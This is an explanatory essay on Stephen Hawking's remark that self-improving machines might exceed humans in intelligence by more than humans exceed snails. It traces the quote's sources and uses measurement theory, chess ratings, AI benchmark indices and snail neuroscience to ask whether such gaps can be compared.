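# Hawking's snail comparison: could machines exceed human intelligence as far as humans exceed snails?

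## What Hawking said, and the claims it contains

In October 2015, Stephen Hawking wrote that if machines became able to improve themselves, they might end up exceeding humans in intelligence by more than humans exceed snails. Hawking (1942–2018) was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, famous for his work on black holes, who often spoke and wrote about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in his last years. His one-sentence remark about snails rests on several assumptions that a reader can accept or reject separately.

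### The Reddit session

The sentence comes from an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA), a question session on the discussion website Reddit. Readers posted questions and voted on them on 27 July 2015, the day *Fortune* announced the event in *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything* (Darrow, 2015). Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, did not reply live. He chose the questions he felt able to answer, and the moderators posted his replies in October. They explain the procedure in their introduction to *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023), a repost of a copy that an online archive made on 8 October 2015. A few days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had Hawking on its scientific advisory board, reprinted his answers on AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015).

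Hawking was answering a reader who had asked whether it is impossible for a creature to become more intelligent than its creator and, if not, where people should say "It's enough", so that AI does not overtake them. He replied that things clearly can become more intelligent than their ancestors, since humans are smarter than the ape-like animals they evolved from and "Einstein was smarter than his parents". He drew the line at the point where an AI becomes better than humans at designing AI, because it could then keep improving itself without help. If that happens, he wrote, "we may face an intelligence explosion", and the eventual result could be "machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails". The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a press report of the session, quotes the snail phrase in the same words.

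So the snail comparison belongs to Hawking's answer about the line. His examples about creators don't quite fit the question, because apes did not design humans and Einstein's parents did not design him. These cases refute a general rule that nothing can surpass what it came from, but the reader was asking about makers. A computer that wins at Go, which Hawking mentions elsewhere, is a closer case, since people built it and it then beat people at the game.

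### The confusion with 2014

Hawking argued twice in 2014 that machines might surpass people. Neither text mentions snails, though people often include the snail remark among his warnings from that year.

In May 2014 Hawking wrote an article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, prompted by the film *Transcendence*, which was then in cinemas. The Independent published it under a headline that began with his name. The article's main argument for superhuman machines is that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" so as to compute better than human brains do. It also cites the mathematician Irving John Good, who in 1965 described how machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. It compares the situation to one in which aliens send a message that they will arrive in a few decades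 and humanity does next to nothing to prepare.

On 2 December 2014 the BBC broadcast an interview in which Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* and AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) both quote him as saying that machines could redesign themselves at an ever increasing rate, and that humans could not keep up because biological evolution is slow. Neither report includes the snail comparison. News reports may omit some of what he said, but both would probably have quoted such a memorable line.

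The mix-up most likely comes from Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, some months after his death. Its chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, combines all three texts without dating them. The particles and the alien message come from the May 2014 article, the machines that redesign themselves from the BBC interview, and Einstein's parents and the snail from the Reddit answers. The chapter also contains a phrase from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot and a sceptic whom the BBC had asked for a second opinion. He told the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", and the chapter uses the same phrase to describe what unnamed "others believe". A reader who recognises the 2014 passages could easily assume that the snail, a few paragraphs away, is equally old. The Reddit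 answers can also be dated too late. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* presents another passage from them, about ants, as part of his last writings, when it was already three years old.

Hawking's wording is more confident in the book than on Reddit. On Reddit he wrote "If this happens", but in the book the sentence begins "When an artificial intelligence (AI) becomes better than humans at AI design", which treats the event as something to expect. He also writes in the book that if computers keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they will probably overtake humans at some point in the next hundred years. On Reddit he had told another reader not to trust anyone who claimed to be sure that human-level AI would, or would not, arrive in that reader's lifetime. The book does keep the "may" in the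 snail sentence.

### The earthworm premise

The book adds an argument that appears in neither the 2014 article nor the Reddit answers. Hawking sees "no significant difference" between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes. He also thinks evolution implies that there can be "no qualitative difference" between an earthworm's brain and a human's. He concludes that computers can in principle emulate human intelligence, "or even better it".

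The earthworm premise supports the snail comparison. To claim that machines exceed humans by more than humans exceed snails, one must assume that all three have the same thing in different amounts. If human thought were a wholly different sort of process from whatever goes on in a snail, there would be no common scale for comparing them. If one accepts the earthworm premise, snails, humans and computers all do the same kind of thing, and some do it far better than others.

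But the premise is easy to overinterpret. Common descent suggests that brains changed by small steps, but many small steps can add up to an ability that the starting point lacked altogether. And even if brains differ only in degree, they may differ along many dimensions, in which case intelligence is not a single quantity that a snail has less of.

The words "or even better it" need separate support, because a computer that emulates a human brain perfectly is only as intelligent as that human. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the intelligence explosion, Chalmers (2010) argues that past a certain stage, emulating brains more faithfully does not produce more intelligent systems. Hawking supports the claim that machines can do better than brains with his physics argument from 2014, which he repeats later in the chapter.

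People tend to hear the remark as describing a difference in kind, since a snail cannot follow a conversation at all. That reading is also in some tension with Hawking's earthworm premise, which denies that worms and people differ in kind.

### Mice, beetles and worms

Hawking didn't give a source for the snail comparison, although in the same session he credited Steve Omohundro with a different argument, about the drives an AI would develop. Other writers had already used animal comparisons for the same purpose.

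Chalmers used a mouse for his comparison. He writes AI+ for artificial intelligence that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for AI of far greater than human level. He suggests that AI++ be "at least as far beyond the most intelligent human" as that human "is beyond a mouse". This comparison is part of a definition, so it cannot be true or false. It becomes part of a forecast when Chalmers argues that there will be AI++ unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. He says that AI+ and AI++ make sense only if there is such a thing as intelligence and it can be compared between systems, and he assumes both at first to keep the argument simple.

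The philosopher Nick Bostrom used smaller animals in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wanted to correct people's tendency to picture a very intelligent machine as a sort of scientific genius, which they do because their sense of "smart" and "stupid" comes from the range they see among humans. Following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom thinks that range is trivial next to the distance between any human and a superintelligence. He writes that it might be more accurate to think of the machine as smart in the way an average human is smart "compared with a beetle or a worm". He offers this as an aid to thought, and adds that familiar measures such as IQ would be of no use for such a machine.

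Bostrom also used animals to make a point that hardly depends on the size of the gap. *Superintelligence 5*, an online guide to the book, summarises his notion of "quality superintelligence" as a mind that can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, even if it is no better or faster at the things humans already do. Humans stand in roughly that relation to other animals.

Hawking describes a machine that exceeds humans in intelligence by more than humans exceed snails. If a mouse is more intelligent than a snail, this is a larger gap than Chalmers's definition requires, because Chalmers compares humans with a mouse. Whether it is also larger than the gap Bostrom suggests depends on how a snail ranks against the beetle in his comparison, and it is not clear that anyone could rank the two.

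### What the words mean

Hawking did not define intelligence on Reddit, but he describes it in two ways in the 2018 chapter. He says AI researchers relate it to rationality, the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, and near the end he calls it the ability to adapt to change. This report uses a definition close to the researchers': intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It doesn't require language, schooling or a brain, so we can at least ask about a snail's intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose work *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites in a discussion of how alien machine minds might be, also wanted a definition that would fit systems very unlike humans.

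General intelligence is the same capacity across a broad range of goals and environments. A program that can only play chess, even superbly, has almost none of it. Superintelligence is Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

These definitions do not depend on consciousness. Chalmers also leaves it out for the purposes of his argument and measures intelligence by what a system does and is disposed to do, because machines whose outputs looked superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they really understood anything. He treats speed separately too, so he does not count a mind as more intelligent merely because it runs faster. The working definition can count a faster mind as more intelligent, since it will reach some goals in time that a slower one misses.

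### Four claims in one sentence

With the terms in place, the sentence comes apart into four premises:

1. **Comparability claim:** it makes sense to rank snails, humans and machines as more or less intelligent.
2. **Size claim:** it makes sense to compare the distances between them, so that one gap can be larger than another.
3. **Room claim:** minds far above the human level are possible.
4. **Route claim:** some process, such as self-improvement, could produce them.

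Hawking's "if" and "may" hedge only the room and route claims: he says that such machines might come about if AI overtakes humans at AI design. He still needs the comparability and size claims outright, even to say "may", because one gap between minds can be larger than another only if "larger" means something when applied to such gaps.

The size claim depends on the comparability claim, since things with no order have no distances between them. But the comparability claim could be true without the size claim. Someone who hears only the finishing order of a race knows who won, but not whether the winner led by a second or an hour. If intelligence has only an order, machines could rank above humans and humans above snails, but "by more than" would mean nothing. Chalmers faces a version of this problem. He grants that if his argument for AI++ works on one measure of intelligence, it almost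 certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He responds by allowing only measures that fit our intuitive judgements well enough, which helps only if we have reliable intuitions about distances as well as order.

Critics dispute the comparability claim. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports the view that machine and human intelligence do not lie on a single scale, because a system can exceed humans on some dimensions and simply be different on others. Even on this view, one mind ranks above another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at some.

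The room claim could be false even if there is a good scale for comparing minds, because humans might be near the top of it. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about the intelligence explosion, argues that they are not, because human ability reflects accidents such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull fits through a primate's birth canal. Chalmers also thinks an upper limit at the human level is implausible, but he lists it among the ways to resist his argument. He also lists the subtler possibility that humans are at a local maximum, where better minds are possible in principle but there is no easy path to them from here.

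That local maximum could weaken the route claim but would not affect the room claim. The route claim is the easiest of the four to reject without rejecting the others. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for rapid self-improvement relies on growth assumptions without enough support. A reader could accept all of this and still think that minds have an order, that the gaps have sizes and that physics allows minds far above ours. The route claim could also be true even if self-improvement failed, because it requires only that some process lead to such minds. Chalmers mentions artificial evolution and the enhancement of human brains as other routes. But the route claim depends on the room claim, since no process can produce an impossible mind.

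If the comparability claim fails completely, and "more intelligent than a snail" is just a loose way of talking, then Hawking's sentence has no clear meaning, but much of his worry remains. Chalmers shows this by restating the argument without the word "intelligence" and without comparing whole minds. He assumes that there is some capacity G, such as programming ability, for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. He also assumes that people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, and that a second capacity H, which people care about, rises when G rises enough. Under those conditions, G increases rapidly and H rises with it. The argument then depends on whether G and H do rise together, which Chalmers admits is more plausible for some capacities, such as the capacity to do science, than for others, such as the capacity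 to be happy.

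## What would make one gap in intelligence larger than another

To test Hawking's claim about the size of the gap, we need a measure of intelligence that lets us compare gaps. Several existing measures might work, from chess ratings to a formula that covers every task a computer could simulate, but a gap that looks large on one can look small on another.

### Order, differences and ratios

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness, and its members never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement. The kind depends on what we can check about the things we are measuring.

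On an ordinal scale, we can check only which of two things has more of a quality. Geologists rank minerals by hardness this way, and any numbers in the right order would work equally well. On an interval scale, we can also check whether two differences are equal. Equal differences in degrees Celsius, for example, correspond to equal expansions of the liquid in a thermometer, although the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so we can say that one thing is twice as long as another.

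Suppose somebody gives a snail, a human and a machine intelligence scores of 1, 10 and 18. The human leads the snail by 9 points and the machine leads the human by 8, so this machine does not exceed us by more than we exceed snails. Squaring the scores gives 1, 100 and 324. The order is the same, but the human now leads the snail by 99 and the machine leads the human by 224, which makes Hawking's comparison true. If we use ratios of the original scores instead, the human's lead is several times larger than the machine's, because the human has 10 times the snail's score and the machine has 1.8 times the human's.

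| Way of comparing | Human over snail | Machine over human |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between 1, 10 and 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Differences between the squares | 99 | 224 |
| Ratios between 1, 10 and 18 | 10 times | 1.8 times |

If the scores show only an order, the squared scores are as good as the original ones, and there is no fact about which gap is larger. *Basic Measurement Theory*, a chapter on the logic of measurement, gives a general test. A numerical statement is meaningful only if it stays true or stays false under every permitted change of scale. If two days have highs of 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the ratio of the highs is 1.10, but in Celsius it is 1.15, so "10% hotter" is not a fact about the weather. Ratios of differences pass the test. If three days have highs of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

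If intelligence is measured on an interval scale, converting to another interval scale can't change which of Hawking's two gaps is larger. The conversion multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds a constant. The constant cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, and both gaps grow or shrink by the same factor, so the larger one stays larger. Squaring the scores can change which gap is larger, and Stevens uses it as a check. If a scale still serves its purpose after all its values are squared, it isn't even an interval scale.

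We can tell from a ranking alone that one gap is larger than another if it contains the other. If a machine ranks above a human and a human above a snail, then the gap between snail and machine is larger than the gap between snail and human. But Hawking compares the gap between snail and human with the gap between human and machine, and neither contains the other. To compare them, we need some way of telling when two differences in intelligence are equal.

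Stevens thought that intelligence scales were ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. He also thought that psychologists could do without a true zero, because the human traits they measure are usually large compared with the differences between people. That reason is weaker when the comparison includes a snail, since nobody knows how close to zero a snail's intelligence is. Without a true zero, we can add 90 to the scores above to get 91, 100 and 108, which changes the human from ten times as intelligent as the snail to about 10% more intelligent.

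### Why nobody can have an IQ of 1,000

People often describe an imagined superintelligence as having an enormous IQ. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence* that IQ was originally a quotient, calculated by dividing a child's mental age, as estimated by a test, by the child's real age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. By that definition, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 1,000 would perform like a normal hundred-year-old, which is not what people mean by superintelligence.

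Psychologists have since given up mental age, which never applied to adults. They now give a test to a large sample of people and convert the results to fit a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, commonly, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means that someone did better than about 98% of the population sampled. The even spacing of the points comes from the bell curve, so it doesn't show that the step from 100 to 115 is the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but that correlation doesn't supply a unit of ability either.

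An IQ of 1,000 would lie 60 standard deviations above the mean. On an exact bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^780 would score that high. Only about eight billion people are alive, and the highest scorer among them would have an IQ of about 195. IQ expresses a person's rank among other people, so a higher score would not correspond to any rank.

Legg and Hutter point out that if we included machines in the comparison group for IQ, the group would keep changing as technology advanced. A machine's IQ would fall whenever engineers released better machines, even if it still solved the same problems. They conclude that a measure for machines has to be absolute, meaning independent of how anyone else performs. IQ can't be used for snails either, since a snail cannot take the test.

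### Chess ratings

Chess players have a scale on which differences do mean something. It takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, and it connects ratings with results. If a player's opponent has a rating D points higher, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Between equal players, D is 0 and E is ½. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, E is 1/11, or about 0.09. Against one 800 points stronger, E is 1/(1 + 10²) = 1/101, or about 1 point in 100 games. A player would score that point by winning one game or drawing two, and losing the rest.

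The best chess programs are rated roughly 800 points above the best human players. The top humans have ratings a little above 2,800, while the strongest programs, such as Stockfish, are rated around 3,600 on separate lists. The gap is only approximate because the programs on those lists play one another and hardly ever play people, so the two sets of ratings have no firm common reference point.

The same formula gives a strong club player rated 2,000 an expected score of about 1 point in 100 games against someone rated 2,800. So in chess, the best machine's lead over the best human is crushing, but it's about the same as the best human's lead over a strong club player.

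This comparison has a definite meaning because anyone can check it against the results of games. *Basic Measurement Theory* sets out the mathematics of such systems, in which each player has a strength v and the chance that player a beats player b is v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)). Such strengths exist only if odds multiply along a chain. If a beats b ten times for every loss, and b beats c ten times for every loss, then a must beat c a hundred times for every loss. Real players might violate this. If a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a, no set of ratings will fit the results. Elo ratings are, in effect, logarithms of these strengths, with 400 points for every factor of ten.

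The same game results can be expressed as either ratings or strengths, and the choice matters for claims like Hawking's. If three players have ratings of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,800, the gaps between them are 1,000 and 800 points, so the lower gap is larger. Their strengths are about 316, 100,000 and 10,000,000, which makes the upper gap about a hundred times larger than the lower one.

We can resolve this by deciding what a gap means before measuring it. If the size of a gap means how lopsided a match would be, then differences in rating and ratios of strength both put the lower pair further apart, because its odds are about 316 to 1 and the other pair's are 100 to 1. Differences in strength don't correspond to anything that happens on the board, so there is no reason to use them. Hawking's sentence has no such definition. We know what it means for a machine to beat a champion 99 times out of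 100, but there is no match between a human and a snail whose score would measure how much more intelligent the human is.

Even in chess, ratings could not measure how far a snail is below the champion. The formula never gives an expected score of exactly 0, however large the rating difference D becomes, so no finite rating fits a creature that loses every game. The snail's losses would not show whether it was 3,000 or 30,000 points below the champion.

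### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A chess rating also covers only one task, and Hawking was presumably thinking of general intelligence. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, publishes an index that combines many tasks, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but different models have often been tested on different ones. A single benchmark also stops being informative once most models get nearly everything right.

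Ho and colleagues handle this by treating a benchmark much like an opponent in chess. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how widely its problems vary in difficulty. The model's predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. The team had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing them all.

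The data do not determine a zero or a unit. The predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes. Capability is therefore measured on an interval scale, and Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by convention, using a benchmark called WinoGrande as the reference. Epoch's published index uses a different convention with larger numbers. On either version, we can compare the gaps between models, but calling one model twice as capable as another is meaningless.

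Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put the best model's score at 125.8 in March 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). GPT-5 exceeded GPT-4 by about 24 points, more than the roughly 17 points by which Astra exceeds GPT-5. This comparison has the same form as Hawking's. If the statistical model behind the index is right, the comparison does not depend on an arbitrary choice of zero or unit, but it does depend on which benchmarks are included. Epoch's figures also vary slightly between editions.

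A 24-point gap is hard to interpret on its own. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring gaps against familiar ones, using the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit. By their figures, OpenAI's o1-mini was about half a step above GPT-4. They admit that this method has limits, since even someone who has used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 might have no idea what a system two steps further on could do.

The index also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, and Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A different mix of benchmarks would therefore change some of the gaps.

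The S-shaped curve is flat at both ends, so differences in ability there don't show up in the scores. As Ho and colleagues note, OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second is much more capable. The same thing happens at the top. In 2025 the team estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond current models, but QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and Epoch had declared it saturated. Epoch can extend the scale upwards with harder benchmarks, as long as someone can write them. Extending it down to snails would require easier benchmarks and a chain of intermediate creatures or programs, some of which scored between the two extremes on each benchmark.

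### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale whose unit is easier to grasp. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human an hour, however long the model takes.

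In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 is larger in minutes (260 versus 56.5), but the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is larger as a ratio (17 versus about 5). METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, too little to change either comparison.

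The squaring problem also arises with published measurements of real systems. Time is a ratio scale, and both statements about minutes are true. But we can't assume they also hold for intelligence, because we have no obvious reason to think that each extra minute of task length takes the same amount of additional intelligence. Going from one minute to two may well be a greater achievement than going from 300 to 301.

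Some evidence supports using ratios. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithms of METR's horizons and found a close fit (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). They estimate that one unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. Equal steps on the benchmark scale therefore roughly correspond to equal multiplications of task length, and two methods that began from different data give similar spacing. This makes the ratio reading more convenient, and perhaps more natural. It does not prove that the steps are equal amounts of intelligence, since both scales could stretch the same range of ability in the same way.

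In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer ones. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not consider them robust. METR could extend its scale with longer tasks, but it would have to find people to spend weeks on each one.

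Longer tasks would still not let us measure Hawking's two gaps. The scale defines a task's length as the time a skilled human takes to do it. Skilled humans therefore have no ordinary position on the scale, since they can do tasks of any length, while a snail can do none of them.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected definitions by psychologists and reduced them to much the same idea as the working definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this into a formula:

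Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in a set E.

Here Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far, whether a program or a person follows it. An environment μ is a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Rewards define the agent's goal, much as food does for an animal in training.

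V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, someone who always guesses one is right half the time, and someone who always guesses two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes strategy. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can never exceed 1. Legg and Hutter set this limit so that an endless game doesn't produce an infinite score.

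There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit of complexity halves it.

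They favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. A measure that gives simple environments more weight rewards agents that expect simple patterns.

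Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. An agent that acts at random scores low. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. It even beats Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Unlike IQ, the scale is also absolute, so one agent's score doesn't change when others improve.

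But nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. One could estimate an agent's score by testing the agent in randomly generated environments. Legg and Hutter would not guess how people would score. They think a human's score may not be very high compared with those of some learning algorithms, because human brains specialise in handling what human senses deliver.

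### How the weights decide

Critics have also attacked the use of Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many decisions, but rejects the razor as the formula's justification. The dispute matters because different weights can produce different rankings.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and an auction. Agent P earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the auction, and agent Q earns 0.4 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze has 1 bit and the shortest for the auction has 3, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/8. P then scores 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475, and Q scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. On another machine the lengths are swapped, so P scores 0.1125 + 0.1 = 0.2125, and Q scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. P counts as more intelligent on the first machine and Q on the second, although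 neither agent's behavior has changed.

One might hope that Hawking's comparison escapes this, because a human could be better than a snail at both tasks and a machine better than a human at both. That does protect the order, but it does not protect the sizes of the gaps:

| | Maze | Auction | Υ if the maze has more weight | Υ if the auction has more weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
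| Human | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3375 | 0.2250 |
| Machine | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4625 | 0.5375 |

If the maze has more weight, the human exceeds the snail by 0.275 and the machine exceeds the human by 0.125. If the auction has more weight, the gaps are 0.1625 and 0.3125, so the machine's lead is larger. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Humans gained most of their lead over the snail in the maze, and the machine gained most of its lead over humans in the auction, so the choice of weights determines which lead is larger.

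Averages over tasks have this weakness even without Kolmogorov complexity. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, observe that two AI systems can have the same average while one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose arranging tasks by difficulty and looking at how success falls off as difficulty rises. This shows more than an average does, but the problem of units remains. Their measure of spread uses squared distances between difficulties, but they require only that difficulty rise with the resources a task takes, which fixes the order of the tasks but not the distances between them.

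Legg and Hutter knew that their scores depended on the reference machine. They took some comfort from a theorem that switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. But each bit of change halves or doubles a weight, so a translator of only 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million. They conceded that rankings can change, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple.

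Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, always takes the action with the highest expected reward, using the same kind of weights as the measure. If AIXI and the measure share a reference machine, AIXI gets the maximum score. Leike and Hutter take AIXI's first action and define an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and full reward forever after any other. They then choose a new reference machine for the measure that gives this environment nearly all the weight. AIXI now scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. Conversely, for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

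The construction can also turn a tiny difference between agents into a huge gap in their scores. If the environment where the first action decides the score has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Two agents that differ only in that action can therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". That is a little strong as a description of how people could use it, since nobody would choose these machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine. One attempt relied on how easily different machines can simulate one another, but it did not produce a mathematical answer. We could also require that a machine need only a short translator to and from some standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard.

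They also prove that if the tasks include every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other. One agent dominates another if it at least matches it on every task and beats it on some. But whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. So even the claim that humans are better than snails at everything has to be restricted to tasks that somebody has reason to care about. With that restriction, the claim can be quite reasonable. It can also be reasonable to weight tasks by how much we care about them. If we care about science and engineering, for example, we can give those tasks more weight and ask how large the gaps are, but then we are comparing ability at the things we chose.

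### A scale with a top

Legg and Hutter's scale limits how far machines could exceed humans, while Hawking's sentence suggests no limit. Every score lies between 0 and 1, and AIXI has the highest score for a given reference machine. No real machine can match AIXI exactly, because AIXI is not computable, but computable agents can in principle come as close as one likes.

A machine can exceed humans by at most the distance from the human score to the maximum score. For that distance to be greater than the distance from snails to humans, the human score must be below the midpoint between the snail score and the maximum. For example, if snails scored 0.1 and the maximum were 0.9, humans would have to score less than 0.5. If humans scored 0.5 or more, Hawking's comparison would be false of every possible machine.

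Nobody knows which side of the midpoint humans are on. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, doubts that we are close to the top but says he cannot rule it out. He adds that a ceiling on the scores might not be a ceiling on what we intuitively call intelligence, because the choice of scale matters here too. A score I with a maximum of 1 can be converted to 1/(1 − I), which keeps the same order and has no maximum. If a snail, a human and a machine score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the human leads the snail by 0.5 and the machine leads the human by only 0.3. After the conversion, the scores are about 1.1, 2.5 and 10, and the machine's lead of 7.5 is more than five times the human's lead of 1.4.

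Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a system that improves from 0.998 to 0.999 seems only slightly more intelligent, even though its converted score doubles. But he notes that a slight advantage could decide who survives or holds power among very capable competitors, much as split seconds decide races. A machine could therefore have a decisive advantage over people even if the gap between them on the original scale were much smaller than the gap between people and snails.

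## What separates a human from a snail

Researchers can test both snails and people, so this half of Hawking's comparison is easier to check than the half about future machines. They know a good deal about snails because a snail's nervous system is simple enough to study one cell at a time.

### What a snail can learn

Hawking didn't say which snail he meant. Neuroscientists know the great pond snail, *Lymnaea stagnalis*, best. Its nervous system is a ring of 11 connected ganglia (clusters of neurons). *The unlimited potential of the great pond snail, Lymnaea stagnalis* describes its neurons as mostly large and bright orange, which makes them easy to find and record from. Each neuron has the same position and function in every snail. Researchers have also long studied the sea slug *Aplysia* and the land slug *Limax*. *Monoamines, Insulin and the Roles They Play in Associative Learning* points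 out that people use "snail" and "sluggish" as put-downs, although research on these animals helped to found modern neuroscience.

The simplest kind of learning in these animals is habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated harmless stimulus. *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, but it pulls the gill in less as the touches are repeated.

Pond snails also learn by conditioning. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound predicted food. In operant conditioning, it learns the consequences of its actions. *Identification of Putative Molecules for Adiponectin and Adiponectin Receptor* reports both kinds in the pond snail *Lymnaea*, for behaviors such as feeding and breathing at the surface. The snail can learn to avoid a taste that was paired with something unpleasant, and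 can form a long-term memory of this. It learns this best when slightly starved.

Hunger also affects how a snail looks for food. In *A two-neuron system for adaptive goal-directed decision-making in Lymnaea*, Crossley, Staras and Kemenes (2016) traced its decisions to a core system of two types of neuron. One type signals that food is present, and the other reflects how hungry the snail is and adjusts its behavior when there is no food. The system switches between low and high energy use depending on the decision. By this report's working definition, the snail has some intelligence because it uses information to achieve a goal.

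A single cell can set off much of a snail's feeding behavior. Crossley, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Functional mapping of the molluscan brain guided by synchrotron X-ray tomography*, scanned whole *Lymnaea* brains with X-rays and made a three-dimensional map of the two ganglia that control feeding. The map led them to a previously undescribed neuron below the surface. When they passed a current into this neuron in nervous systems removed from snails, the feeding network produced the rhythm of a snail eating (push the mouthparts out, rasp, swallow) for as long as the current lasted.

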